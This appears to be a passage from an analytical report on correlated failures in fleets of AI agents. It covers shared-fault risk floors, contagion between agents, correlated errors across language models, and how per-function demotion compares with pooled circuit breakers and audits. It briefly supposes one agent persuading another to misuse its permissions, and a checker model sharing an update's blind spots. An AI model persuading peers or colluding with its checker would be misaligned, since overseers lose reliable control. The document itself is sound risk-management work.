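Since the trouble sits in a few bad days, an average over all days is a poor measure of it. Risk managers often use *expected shortfall* instead, which is the average loss in the worst cases. For a loss $Y$ and a level $t$ it is

$$\text{ES}_t(Y) = \frac{1}{1-t}\int_t^1 \text{VaR}_u(Y)\,du$$

where $\text{VaR}_u(Y)$, the "value at risk", is the level that the loss stays at or below with probability $u$. With $t = 0.95$, expected shortfall is the average over the worst 5% of periods.

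Nagaraj and Lee use it to work out what a shared fault does to a fleet of any size. Nagaraj works at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland and Lee at the Federal Reserve Board, but the paper is preliminary and the views are their own. They write the loss of agent $k$ in one period as

$$L_k = a_k M B + \xi_k$$

Here $B$ is 1 if the shared fault occurs, which has probability $p$, and 0 otherwise. $M$ is the size of the shared loss, and the *loading* $a_k$ is how strongly it hits agent $k$. The last term, $\xi_k$, is the agent's own bad luck. It has mean $m$ and finite variance, follows the same distribution for every agent, and is independent across agents and of the shared fault. Theorem 2.4 assumes that the loadings average 1 in a large fleet and that $p \le 1-t$. As the number of agents $K$ grows, the expected shortfall of the average loss then approaches a fixed floor:

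$$\text{ES}_t(\bar{L}_K) \to \frac{Mp}{1-t} + m$$

The fleet's average loss is $MB$ times the average loading, plus the average of the agents' own losses. By the law of large numbers, the second term converges to $m$ as the fleet grows, so the average loss approaches $M + m$ when the fault occurs and $m$ when it doesn't. Expected shortfall changes only slightly when the losses change slightly, so it converges to the expected shortfall of this two-valued loss. Because $p \le 1-t$, the worst $1-t$ share of periods includes every period with the fault. Those periods make up a share $p/(1-t)$ of the worst periods, and each adds $M$ to the loss, which gives the formula.

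Suppose $M = 100$, $p = 0.01$, $t = 0.95$ and $m = 2$. In every 100 periods, the worst 5% are five periods, one of which has the fault. The loss is 102 in that period and 2 in each of the other four, so the average over the five is 110/5 = 22. The mean loss over all periods is 100 × 0.01 + 2 = 3. If a firm budgets for the mean, its average loss in the worst 5% of periods would be about seven times its budget.

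The formula needs the condition on $p$. With $p = 0.1$ it would give an expected shortfall of 202, although no period's loss exceeds 102. The true value is 102, because all of the worst 5% of periods have the fault.

The next table gives the same calculation for finite fleets, assuming each function's own losses follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

| Functions | Expected shortfall without a shared fault | With the shared fault |
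|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1 | 23.7 |
| 40 | 2.3 | 22.3 |
| 400 | 2.1 | 22.1 |
| Limit | 2 | 22 |

A fleet of 40 already gets nearly all the available benefit of diversification. These losses are per function, so the firm's total loss in its worst periods still grows with the fleet, reaching about 40 × 22.3 = 892 for 40 functions.

Nagaraj and Lee present the result as the fleet version of a standard result on loan portfolios, where a bank that lends to thousands of borrowers can still lose on many of them in one recession. In their simulation, the expected shortfall settled at 0.752 against a predicted 0.750, but this only confirms the algebra. All the parameters in the paper are illustrative, and nobody has fitted them to a real fleet. The theorem establishes that fleet size is no protection *if* a fault hits every agent, but not how often such faults happen or how much damage they do.

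The paper's summary concludes that monitoring and later detection can't remove the floor and that only limiting shared dependence beforehand can reduce it. Nagaraj and Lee prove a separate theorem to this effect for irreversible harm. For ordinary losses the conclusion seems too strong, because a firm can reduce $M$ by reacting faster. Suppose the loss of 100 builds up evenly over five days before anyone notices. If the firm instead stops the functions after one day, $M$ falls to 20 and the floor falls from 22 to 6. The lower floor is still above the mean and still doesn't depend on fleet size.

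### Failures that spread

Theorem 2.4 covers agents that ignore each other. To model contagion, Nagaraj and Lee connect the agents at random, so that each has $c$ links on average, and let a failure cross each link with probability $q$. The product

$$\beta = cq$$

is the *branching ratio*, roughly the number of further agents that each failing agent takes down. Epidemiologists use a similar number for diseases. If $\beta$ is below 1, the failure dies out after reaching a few agents, however large the fleet. If it's above 1, the failure can run through a share $S$ of the whole fleet, where $S$ is the positive solution of

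$$S = 1 - e^{-\beta S}$$

Suppose each function in the invented firm passes its output to three others, and one in four bad outputs makes the recipient fail. Then $\beta$ is 0.75, and a single failure takes down about four functions, including the first. If half of the bad outputs make the recipient fail, $\beta$ is 1.5 and $S$ is 0.58, so a large outbreak would hit about 23 of the 40 functions. The chance that a randomly placed failure starts such an outbreak is also 58%; otherwise, the outbreak stays small. The formulas describe very large fleets, so they are only approximate for 40 functions.

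A firm can lower $\beta$ by checking data before it passes from one function to the next, which reduces $q$. It can also divide the fleet into $m$ groups with no links between them. A failure that starts in one place then reaches at most a share $S/m$ of the fleet, or about six functions in the example if there are four groups. That protection disappears if failures start in several groups at once, as they do after a bad model update, so dividing the fleet helps much less against a common cause than against contagion.

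Failures can spread through persuasion as well as through shared data and credentials. One agent can write to another and persuade it to do something harmful using its own legitimate permissions. If each agent can address $c'$ others and each request succeeds with probability $p'$, the branching ratio becomes $cq + c'p'$. Nagaraj and Lee give an example with 0.8 for the technical links and 0.4 for persuasion. Each is below the threshold of 1, but together they make 1.2, and a large outbreak reaches 31% of the fleet. Adding the two assumes that a persuaded agent spreads the failure by both routes. If it can spread the failure only by persuasion, the branching ratio is the larger of the two numbers, 0.8, and this fleet would be safe. Persuasion is probably a small risk for office functions that only read each other's structured records, and a larger one for agents that chat freely.

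Agents can also respond to each other more gradually. A fraud function may become stricter when the refund function flags more cases, and the refund function may take the extra fraud alerts as a reason to flag even more. Nagaraj and Lee describe this by adding $\lambda$ times the average loss of the other agents to each agent's own loss, with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. A loss of 1 then causes a further $\lambda$, which causes a further $\lambda^2$, and so on:

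$$1 + \lambda + \lambda^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\lambda}$$

At $\lambda = 0.5$ the multiplier is 2, so in the earlier example the floor rises from 22 to 44 and the mean loss from 3 to 6. Without a shared fault, a large fleet would lose a steady 4 per function instead of 2, and no period would be worse than average. A constant response therefore amplifies a shared shock but doesn't create one.

More surprisingly, if agents respond more strongly when conditions are bad, their losses rise and fall together even if every agent runs on a different model. Suppose the mean loss is 2 when $\lambda$ is 0, its normal value, and $\lambda$ jumps to 0.5 in 1% of periods. The average loss in a large fleet then rises to 4 in those periods. Its expected shortfall is 2.4 and its mean is 2.02, so in this example the effect is real but small compared with a floor of 22.

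Nobody has yet shown that AI agents behave this way, and Nagaraj and Lee call it a conjecture. They cite a 2025 experiment by Hansen and Lee, in which language models played a trading game previously run with finance professionals. The models followed their own information 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for the professionals, so by default they copied each other less. Some began to follow the crowd when instructed to maximise profit. A firm's prompts may therefore matter more for $\lambda$ than its choice of model, though the experiment didn't test whether stress raises $\lambda$.

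### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Running functions on several models fully solves the problem of a shared model only if the models fail independently, and there is good evidence that they don't.

Software engineers met the same problem when they tried to make critical programs safer by having several teams write versions separately and taking a vote among the outputs. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this idea with programs that students wrote independently from one specification. The programs failed on the same inputs more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because some inputs are hard and separate people make similar mistakes on them.

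Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found something similar for AI in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They counted how often two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong had picked the same wrong answer. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% if the models had picked randomly among the wrong answers. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, it was 42%, compared with 13%. On the second leaderboard, agreement was about 7 percentage points higher between models from the same company, and also about 7 points higher between models with the same architecture.

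Random picking is a weak baseline, though, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. Also, if the answer key has a mistake, two models that agree on the "wrong" answer may both be right. The comparisons between models are more informative. Two related Llama models from Meta agreed on 97% of their shared errors, so a close relative of the main model may be a poor fallback. Kim and colleagues know of no public link between a Google model and one from the company Writer, but the two agreed on 99.87% of their shared errors, so a firm that chose them for variety would have got almost none.

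More accurate models also had more similar errors, even across companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, report the same trend among 130 models, with a measure that allows for the fact that accurate models agree a lot anyway. The measure builds on an older one called *error consistency*:

$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

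where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share that one would expect if their errors were independent. Two models with 90% accuracy would match on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of questions by luck. If they actually match on 91%, $k$ is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. Goel and colleagues refine this by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by using the probabilities that each model gives to the possible answers. They concede that multiple-choice tests are not how people normally use these models. Both studies also cover models that are now old, and whether the newest ones are even more alike is an open question.

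Goel and colleagues also found that models used as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after correcting for accuracy. When a firm has a second model check the first one's decisions, the checker may therefore approve mistakes it would have made itself.

Kim and colleagues' simulation of hiring comes closest to testing a business function. Each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants for the same job description. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank them, around 20% got none. The 20% presumably overstates the shared error, because applicants who are a bad match for the job should rank low on every list.

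These studies suggest that a second model is less useful than it first appears, but they measure shared mistakes at one point in time, not the effects of an update. Two companies are unlikely to make the same bad change on the same day, so a second provider's model can be a good fallback after a bad update even if it shares many of the first model's ordinary errors. It is probably much less useful for catching those errors.

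### From the same model to the same failures

None of this evidence measures $r$ for a single firm that gives one model different questions. Kim and Goel and their colleagues gave the same questions to different models. The main reason to expect a high $r$ is that a change to the model reaches every function.

But the same update can crash the invoice function and improve the one that drafts letters. In Theorem 2.4, this means that the loadings $a_k$ vary widely and some are negative. If an update fully affects ten of the 40 functions and doesn't affect the rest, the average loading is 0.25 and the fleet's floor falls from 22 to 7, although the floor for those ten functions is still 22.

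A single $r$ for the whole fleet is therefore a simplification. Functions that parse structured output may fail almost simultaneously, while those that write free text fail independently. Nagaraj and Lee suggest a register that records the model, prompts, tools and credentials each agent shares with others. A firm worried about updates would do well to add the output format, the use of images, the languages and any fixed cut-offs, since these often determine whether a change does harm.

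The larger difficulty is that updates are rare. Suppose the firm has measured how much each of six updates changed the errors of every function. That gives only six data points for any two functions. If their measured correlation is 0.2, a rough 95% interval for the true value runs from −0.73 to 0.87. Having 780 pairs among the 40 functions doesn't solve this, because all the pairs are measured over the same six updates, and one odd update distorts every correlation.

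The chance of a bad update is just as hard to estimate. A firm that has seen ten updates without a fleet-wide failure can rule out only failure rates above 26% per update, with 95% confidence. It would need about 60 updates without a failure to lower that limit to 5%. Nagaraj and Lee note that a fleet may have had at most one such event in its history. They recommend assuming values for a stress scenario and varying them, instead of relying on an estimate.

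A firm can still get more data by replaying its saved cases on older versions of the model, if the provider keeps those versions available. Each past release then counts as one more update, including those from before the firm automated most of its functions. This might raise the number of updates from six to ten or twelve, which is enough to find groups of functions that tend to move together but too few to estimate $r$ precisely. Until it has a better estimate, the firm should probably plan for any $r$ between 0.05 and 0.5, which means treating its 40 functions as equivalent to somewhere between 14 independent functions (at 0.05) and two (at 0.5).

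## Why demoting functions one at a time can fall short

A firm that grants autonomy function by function already has one safeguard against a bad update. If a function's audits show too many errors, it loses the right to act alone, and from then on a clerk approves its decisions. When an update damages many functions, this should eventually happen to each of them. The argument for an extra control at portfolio level is that it can take too long, or need more reviewers than the firm has. It has five premises:

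1. Each demotion rule uses the record of a single function.
2. A small decline that all functions share can stay below every function's limit for days.
3. The extra errors add up across the firm in the meantime.
4. All demoted functions draw on one pool of reviewers.
5. Where a model does the checking, the update may have changed the checker too.

### How demotion prevents harm

Demotion doesn't make the model more accurate, but it lowers the chance that a wrong answer does damage. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, write the expected loss per decision as

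$$E[\text{Loss}] = P(F) \times P(H \mid F, A) \times E[S \mid H]$$

where $F$ is a failure of the system, $H$ is harm, $S$ is the size of the loss and $A$ is the level of automation, from 0 to 1. Demotion works on the middle term, the probability that a failure turns into harm. If harm occurs exactly when the firm carries out a wrong decision, this term is the share of wrong decisions that nobody stops. A firm can estimate it by planting errors and counting how many its clerks catch.

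In Srivastava and Sah's example, a lender handles 1,000 credit applications a month, the system fails on 3% of them, and each harmful failure costs $50,000. With almost full automation, 85% of failures cause harm, so the lender expects 25.5 harmful failures and a loss of $1,275,000 a month. If people review every approval above $10,000, only 15% of failures cause harm, and the expected loss falls to $225,000. Srivastava and Sah made up the 85% and 15% for illustration, and they leave testing the framework on real incidents to later work.

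The formula assumes that the system fails equally often at every level of automation, so that $P(F \mid A) = P(F)$. Srivastava and Sah say this might not hold, because firms may test highly automated systems more thoroughly, and because such systems may handle more decisions and so meet more unusual cases. Their main example is the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after new software reactivated old code. They concede that the high level of automation there may have discouraged careful testing. The assumption is probably safer when a function is demoted, because the same model handles much the same requests the day before and the day after.

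The formula treats the middle term as a property of one system, but in a fleet, the chance that a clerk stops a wrong refund also depends on how many other functions need clerks that day.

### Rules that use one function's record

Most published schemes demote functions one at a time. Weber and Taneja apply their rule separately to each skill, *HAIF* to each type of task, and *Soei* to each class of coding task. None of their stated demotion criteria compares one function's errors with another's. Malik's system for cloud networks is an exception, because a spike in the overall failure rate can put all its agents in advisory mode.

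The teams could easily add up their errors using the registry that *HAIF* requires, which lists every delegated task with its autonomy level and past performance. But someone would have to do this every day and have the authority to act on the total, and a firm that arranges this has already built a portfolio-level control.

Another option is to recheck every function whenever the model changes. In *Soei*, replayed tests can trigger automatic demotion after a bad upgrade, before the new version does any real work. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* proposes a more general version, in which a change to the model or its routing can trigger a new assessment of what an agent may do. The agent's authority changes only if that assessment gives a different result, so 40 functions wouldn't lose their autonomy over a harmless update.

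*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) compares ways to decide when an old permission has expired. Permission for a whole session is never rechecked, while confirming every action interrupts the user constantly. Tying permission to an exact fingerprint of the system detects every change in the recorded state, but also cancels permissions after many harmless changes.

Rechecking is the best answer to the first premise, because it deals with the shared cause and needs no fleet-wide statistics. But it works only for changes the firm knows about. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization* explicitly doesn't claim to detect unknown changes, so a silent update or a routing fault at the provider wouldn't trigger a recheck. The firm depends on its audits to catch those.

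### A small decline in every function

Suppose an update raises the error rate in all 40 functions of the invented firm from 2% to 3%. If people audit $n$ decisions, the expected rise in errors, measured in standard deviations of the normal count, is

$$z = \frac{(p_1 - p_0)\sqrt{n}}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}} = \frac{0.01\sqrt{n}}{0.14}$$

where $p_0$ is the old error rate and $p_1$ the new one. One function's daily audit of 200 decisions now contains six errors on average instead of four, a shift of about 1.0 standard deviation. Ordinary luck produces shifts of that size all the time. The pooled audit of 8,000 decisions contains 240 errors instead of 160, which is 6.4 standard deviations.

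If the firm waits for a shift of three standard deviations before it acts, it needs 1,764 audited decisions. One function takes about nine days to collect that many, while the whole fleet takes less than a quarter of a day. On day nine, only about half of the functions will have crossed the threshold, because the expected shift will have just reached it.

The teams can't fix this by setting stricter limits. If a function lost its autonomy at six errors in a day's sample, the rule would catch 56% of the damaged functions on the first day, but it would also demote 21% of the functions on an ordinary day, or eight or nine healthy ones. Larger audits don't solve it either, since checking all 1,000 of a function's daily decisions would raise the shift to only 2.3 standard deviations.

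A better objection is that teams would demote some functions quickly by chance. Suppose each team demotes its function after any day with ten or more errors, a threshold just over three standard deviations above the mean. On an ordinary day, a healthy function has a 0.7% chance of reaching ten errors, so the firm sees one false demotion about every three days. After the update, the chance is 8%, and about three of the 40 functions lose their autonomy on the first day.

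Three or more demotions in one day would happen by chance only about once in 300 days, so the number of demotions is a good alarm. But a rule applied to each function separately doesn't count them, so three teams each start looking for a local fault and the other 37 carry on as before.

### Errors that add up

The update adds only ten errors a day to each function, but 400 a day across the firm. If nothing stops the functions until day nine, the firm makes 3,600 extra errors, compared with 400 if it acts after the first day's pooled audit. The total would be somewhat lower than 3,600 if teams judged each day separately, because a few functions would lose their autonomy earlier.

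Nobody at the firm decided that 1,200 wrong decisions a day would be acceptable, even though every team tolerates error rates below 5%, which together allow up to 2,000 errors a day. In the example, the teams chose 5% because a sample of 200 is too noisy for a lower threshold. If they had chosen it as an acceptable error rate, it would be fair to say that the firm had already accepted the 1,200 errors.

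*The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) recommends making that decision in advance. Firms covered by operational resilience rules state how long an important service may be down. The paper argues that if the service depends on AI, they should also state how wrong it may be before they treat it as failed. A firm could set such a limit for the fleet as well as for each function, perhaps at 1,000 errors a day.

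Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, give the clearest demonstration that individually acceptable actions can together exceed a firm's limit. In their simulation, 50 purchasing agents may each place orders of up to $50,000, and the firm tolerates a total exposure of $250,000. A price alert makes it sensible for all of them to buy at once. Every order passed its own checks, yet the fleet exceeded the firm's limit in all 300 runs, reaching 2.4 times the limit on average.

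With 1,000 agents, exposure reached 48 times the limit. This is less alarming than it sounds because Mohammadi and Bindschaedler kept the limit at $250,000 while the fleet grew. Twenty times as many agents produced twenty times the exposure, and a firm running 1,000 agents would presumably tolerate more than $250,000. The agents also made no mistakes, so the simulation supports only the point that exposure adds up across agents.

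Mohammadi and Bindschaedler propose a shared budget as the remedy. Each order uses up part of it according to how much money the firm probably couldn't recover, and the system refuses further orders once the budget runs out. This kept every run within the limit but let through only 14% of the orders that followed the alert. As the budget runs low, the system can also demote the agents whose spending is least valuable, so a firm can combine a portfolio-level rule with demotion.

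### Too few reviewers

A demoted function in the invented firm needs 1,000 approvals a day but no separate audit. With $d$ functions demoted and audits continuing in the rest, the staff can keep up only if

$$1{,}000d + 200(40 - d) \le 12{,}000$$

which gives $d \le 5$. Even five is optimistic. *SARC* (2026) treats the cases waiting for human review as a queue, and in its model the expected wait grows without limit once the work equals the staff's full capacity. With five functions demoted, every review is in use and one slow morning leaves a backlog that may never clear. With four, 800 reviews a day remain spare.

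A large shared fault pushes the firm past this limit immediately. If errors jump from 2% to 6% in every function, the ten-error rule detects the fault and demotes about 31 of the 40 functions on the first day. The firm then needs over 30,000 reviews a day but can do only 12,000.

Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, prove a general version of this limit. Let $\pi_\theta$ be the share of time that the model spends in condition $\theta$ (working normally, slightly worse and so on), and let $\lambda_{\min}(\theta)$ be the number of cases a day that people must then handle to keep automated errors within a tolerance. If $m$ reviewers can each handle $\mu$ cases a day and

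$$\sum_\theta \pi_\theta\, \lambda_{\min}(\theta) > m\mu$$

then no policy can both respect the tolerance and prevent the queue from growing forever.

The test uses a long-run average, so it can miss rare bad days. Suppose the invented firm needs 8,000 reviews on 99% of days and 40,000 on the other 1%. The average is 8,320, which is below its daily capacity of 12,000, so the firm passes. But one day with all 40 functions demoted leaves 28,000 decisions waiting. If the firm rolls the model back overnight and demand returns to normal, its 4,000 spare reviews a day take a week to clear the backlog, and some customers wait that long for a refund.

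Demotion can make a shortage of reviewers worse. The rules in *HAIF* include immediate demotion when a team finds that it has too few people to check the work. But going from checking a sample, initially 20%, to checking everything multiplies the number of reviews by five. *HAIF* avoids this problem only because its rules also have teams cut their plans when they can't staff the checking, which in practice means doing less work.

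Instead of reviewing every decision in a few functions, a firm could take its 12,000 reviewers off audits and require their approval for a random 30% of decisions in all 40 functions. Suppose, using Srivastava and Sah's invented figures, that 15% of errors cause harm when a person reviews the decision and 85% when nobody does. Then 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.7 × 0.85 = 64% of errors cause harm. If the error rate is 3%, 768 of the day's 1,200 errors cause harm, compared with 680 on an ordinary day before the update and 915 if the firm fully demotes five functions and audits the rest.

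Spreading the reviewers thinly is therefore better in this case, and the random approvals can still serve as an audit sample. But this requires moving staff across all 40 functions at once, which can't be done through a rule that covers only one function. Spreading reviewers thinly is also not enough for a large fault, because at a 6% error rate, 1,536 errors a day would still do harm.

Selecting which decisions to review should work better than choosing them at random. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a study in which sending selected cases to people caught about 15% more real problems than reviewing everything, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Reviewers who check everything have less attention for each case. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) likewise suggests leaving low-risk, reversible actions to automatic rules. It also suggests capping each reviewer's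 load and, above that cap, slowing the work down, adding reviewers or pausing low-priority agents.

It is hard for the firm to pick the risky cases just after an update has changed which cases are risky. Wang and Rachev's best policy sends a case to a person when its risk score is above a cut-off. The cut-off rises as the queue grows. It falls when the AI model gets worse, if the added risk of error outweighs the added congestion. Their analysis assumes that a worse AI model still ranks cases correctly and that errors increase most on the riskiest cases. An update that causes errors on simple invoices through a change in formatting wouldn't fit those assumptions.

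Wang and Rachev also assume that reviewers never make mistakes. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes why reviewers miss things. An agent's records are long and dense, they appear quickly, and parts of them can change or disappear before anyone reads them. A clerk who has 30 seconds to review a refund will probably miss things they would catch in five minutes.

### A checker that changes with the model

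People do the audits in the invented firm, but many firms would like a model to do at least some of the auditing, because a model costs less and can check every decision. If the checker runs on the same model as the functions, an update may change both at once.

Suppose that before the update 2% of decisions are wrong and the checker catches 80% of the errors, so the reported error rate is 1.6%. After the update, 3% are wrong and the checker catches only half, so the reported rate is 1.5%. Errors have risen by half, but the reported rate has fallen slightly. Conversely, if the new version starts to flag 1% of correct decisions as wrong, the pooled audit rises by nearly 80 errors, and the firm appears to have a serious fault even though nothing is wrong with the decisions.

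Pooling doesn't help here, because the average of 40 readings with the same bias is still biased. Both demotion and a portfolio-level control therefore need a measurement that the update can't change, so this premise is no reason to prefer the portfolio-level control.

Adding checkers helps only if they don't all make the same mistakes. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) describes a scheme in which several models vote on a proposed action. The paper warns that a simple majority isn't enough, because models from one family may fail identically. The scheme therefore picks voters from different families and accounts for how often they have been wrong together.

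*The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) raises the same concern about an investment system in which 21 agents build portfolios by different methods and another acts as chief investment officer. If all the agents run on one model, the 21 methods may provide no more diversification than one. The methods are fixed calculations, so the risk lies mainly in the step where models judge each other's work. The paper suggests rerunning the whole process with a mix of models to see how much the results depend on any one of them.

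A firm can fix most of this cheaply by using a checker that stays the same when an update changes the functions. Another company's model normally does, and so does a checker pinned to the old version, until the provider retires that version. In Weber and Taneja's pilot, for example, a Qwen model wrote the answers and a Gemma model, from a different company, scored them. Models from different companies do share many mistakes, as *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) also found in simulated markets, but after an update the checker mainly needs to stay the same. A small human audit can test either kind of checker, so this is the easiest of the five problems to solve.

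### Where demotion does better

The pooled audit is sometimes less sensitive than the per-function audits. If error rates jump from 2% to 6% in three functions and stay normal in the rest, each of the three has 12 errors in its daily sample instead of four, an increase of about four standard deviations. The pooled count rises only from 160 to 184, or 1.9 standard deviations. The ten-error rule has a 77% chance of demoting each damaged function on the first day, and only about a 1% chance of missing all three. A pooled rule set at three standard deviations has about a 16% chance of tripping that day, and if it did, it would restrict 37 healthy functions along with the three damaged ones.

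The pooled audit can miss an update that improves half the functions and damages the other half, because the average doesn't move. The next table gives the expected first-day shift for several faults in the invented firm.

| Fault | Shift in one damaged function | Shift in the pooled audit | What works |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 functions rise to 3% | 1.0 | 6.4 | Pooled audit, on the first day |
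| All 40 rise to 6% | 4.0 | 25.6 | Both detect it, but staff can't review that many functions |
| Three rise to 6% | 4.0 | 1.9 | Demotion, usually on the first day |
| One rises to 10% | 8.1 | 1.3 | Demotion, on the first day |
| 20 rise to 4%, 20 fall to 0% | 2.0 | 0 | Demotion, after about three days of audits |
| 20 rise to 3%, 20 fall to 1% | 1.0 | 0 | Neither is quick |

A pooled measure that responds to the spread between functions, and not only to their average, could detect the last two faults sooner.

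The pooled audit shows a shared fault more clearly than the functions' own audits do when the fault hits more than $\sqrt{K}$ of the $K$ functions. If the same decline hits $m$ of them, the pooled count shifts $m$ times as far as the count of one damaged function, but its standard deviation is $\sqrt{K}$ times as large. In standard deviations, the pooled shift is therefore $m/\sqrt{K}$ times the shift in one damaged function. With 40 functions, $\sqrt{K}$ is about 6.3, so the pooled audit has the advantage when at least seven are damaged.

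This calculation assumes that the functions' error counts vary independently on ordinary days, but busy Mondays or difficult seasons might make them rise and fall together. If they had a correlation of 0.05, the pooled standard deviation would be 1.7 times as large, the shift of 6.4 would shrink to 3.7, and the pooled audit would need 11 damaged functions to have the advantage.

Demoting functions one at a time is enough for a large fault in up to four or five functions. Each function's own record reveals the fault sooner than the pooled record does, the firm has enough reviewers, and the other functions keep working. When an update damages most of the fleet, a small decline takes too long to appear in any one function's record, and a large one creates more approvals than the staff can handle. The firm therefore also needs a rule that uses the pooled record and can restrict many functions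 together. A small fault in a few functions is slow to detect in either record, but it also does the least harm. If the error rates of three functions rise from 2% to 3%, they add 30 errors a day to the firm's usual 800.

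## When an aggregate circuit breaker should trip

To set up an aggregate circuit breaker, a firm has to choose which functions to watch together, which signals to measure, how to combine the readings, how high to set the threshold and what period to cover. It makes sense to choose in that order because each choice affects the next. For example, a firm can't judge whether a threshold of 198 errors a day is too high or too low until it knows how many functions the count covers.

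### Which functions to watch together

The natural group is all functions that run on one model version, since a bad update can affect them all at once. Suppose the invented firm ran 20 functions on one model and 20 on another, and an update to the first model raised its functions' error rate from 2% to 3%. The error rate in a pooled audit of the 20 affected functions would rise by 4.5 standard deviations on the first day. Pooling all 40 would reduce that rise to 3.2 standard deviations, and a trip would also restrict the 20 functions on the unaffected model.

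For grouping functions, the exact model version matters more than the model's name, because a firm may move its functions to a new version in stages. If the first stage covers ten functions and errors rise by the same amount, their pooled audit would shift by 3.2 standard deviations on the first day, early enough to halt the update before it reaches the other 30.

Functions can also share components other than the model. Nagaraj and Lee list common shocks for different kinds of fleet. For coding agents, the shock may be a poisoned software package as well as a model update, and for agents that sort hospital patients by urgency, it may be an update that makes their confidence less reliable. A firm could therefore also group functions by system prompt or software library, but each extra group adds false trips. Ten groups that each trip falsely once every two years would give the firm five false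 trips a year, so it should probably start with model versions and add a group only for a component that changes often.

### Which signals to pool

The *audited error rate* is closest to what the firm cares about. It covers functions that act alone, and if people do the audits, a model update can't change how errors are measured. But it is expensive and usually a few hours to a day old.

The *human override rate* is the share of the model's proposals that people reject or correct. Measuring it requires no extra reviews and can provide a lot of data. Ten functions that each need approval for 1,000 decisions a day produce 10,000 human judgements, more than the invented firm's whole daily audit. But functions that act alone have no overrides, so the rate is unavailable where a bad decision does the most harm. The rate also falls when reviewers get tired and approve everything.

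*Fixed test tasks* are saved cases with known answers, which the firm reruns after each update. This is the only one of the signals that can appear before the new version has made a single real decision. Suppose the firm keeps 50 cases per function, or 2,000 in all, and after an update 30 answers go from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right. If the update made no difference, flips in the two directions would be equally likely, so the imbalance in standard deviations is

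$$\frac{30-10}{\sqrt{30+10}} \approx 3.2$$

The set of tasks has to include cases that the old version got wrong. Otherwise results can only flip from right to wrong, and every update looks bad. Running the tasks daily can also help the firm notice silent updates, although the tasks can't reveal problems with kinds of requests they don't include.

The *rate of risky actions* counts things like large payments, deletions and messages to many customers. Software can count them in all 40,000 daily decisions without waiting for an auditor. If 1% of decisions are risky, the firm sees about 50 an hour over an eight-hour day, give or take seven, so a doubling is obvious within an hour. The count misses many errors, such as a wrongly refused refund. It can also rise for good reasons, as it would with the purchasing agents that Mohammadi and Bindschaedler simulated. Their shared budget counts money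 instead of actions, which seems better, because one payment of €40,000 matters more than ten of €40.

The *number of demotions in a week* is available from the firm's existing rules. It counts functions equally even when they measure quality very differently, but it gives a late warning because several functions must first fail their own tests.

A firm can also combine signals. AWS's *Graceful degradation and configuration management*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, recommends composite alarms that merge several readings into one state of health. It warns that alarms with fixed thresholds tend to go off during routine shifts in traffic or miss a gradual decline. The measurements it discusses are mostly technical, such as latency and token use, so a firm would have to add audits and overrides itself. If the breaker trips only when two signals agree, each limit can be easier to cross.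 Two independent signals that each cross their limit by chance on 5% of days will both do so on the same day about once in 400 days. The audited error rate can probably trip the breaker alone, since it measures the harm directly.

### Mean, maximum or sum of squares

Readings from different functions need a common scale before the firm can combine them. For function $i$ with $k_i$ errors among $n$ audited decisions and a normal error rate $p_0$, the *standardised* count is

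$$z_i = \frac{k_i - np_0}{\sqrt{np_0(1-p_0)}}$$

In the invented firm, the normal count is 4 and the standard deviation is about 2, so a day with 8 errors gives $z_i \approx 2$. Three ways to combine the 40 values are

$$Z = \frac{1}{\sqrt{K}}\sum_{i=1}^{K} z_i, \qquad M = \max_i z_i, \qquad Q = \sum_{i=1}^{K} z_i^2$$

$Z$ is the pooled mean, rescaled so that its standard deviation is 1 on ordinary days if the functions are independent. $M$ depends only on the worst function. $Q$ measures how far the functions are from normal in either direction, because squaring removes the minus signs.

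The sum of squares detects a change that neither the pooled audit nor demotion handles quickly, in which an update raises the error rate to 3% in 20 functions and lowers it to 1% in the other 20. Each function's error rate moves by about one standard deviation, which raises the expected value of each $z_i^2$ by about 1. $Q$ is then about 81. Without the update, its expected value is 40 and its standard deviation is about 9, so $Q$ shifts by more than four standard deviations on the first day.

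The next table compares the three at limits where each trips falsely about once in 400 to 600 days. The limits are 198 errors for the pooled count, 14 errors for the worst single function and 74 for $Q$. The chances in the table are approximate and assume that the functions are independent.

| Fault | Pooled mean trips on day one | Maximum trips | Sum of squares trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 functions rise to 3% | over 99% | 10% | 85% |
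| Three rise to 6% | 15% | 70% | 75% |
| One rises to 10% | 5% | 95% | 85% |
| 20 rise to 3%, 20 fall to 1% | under 1% | 5% | 60% |

Statisticians have studied the same choice for networks of sensors. In a simulation with ten sensors, *Sequential Detection of a Temporary Change in Multivariate Time Series* (2021) found that watching the maximum raised the alarm sooner when one or two sensors had changed, and watching the sum was quicker when three or more had. That threshold is close to the $\sqrt{K}$ rule for pooled audits, which gives about 3.2 for ten sensors. *Optimal sequential detection in multi-stream data* (2015) explains that a plain sum is slow when few streams change, and proposes transforming each score before adding it.

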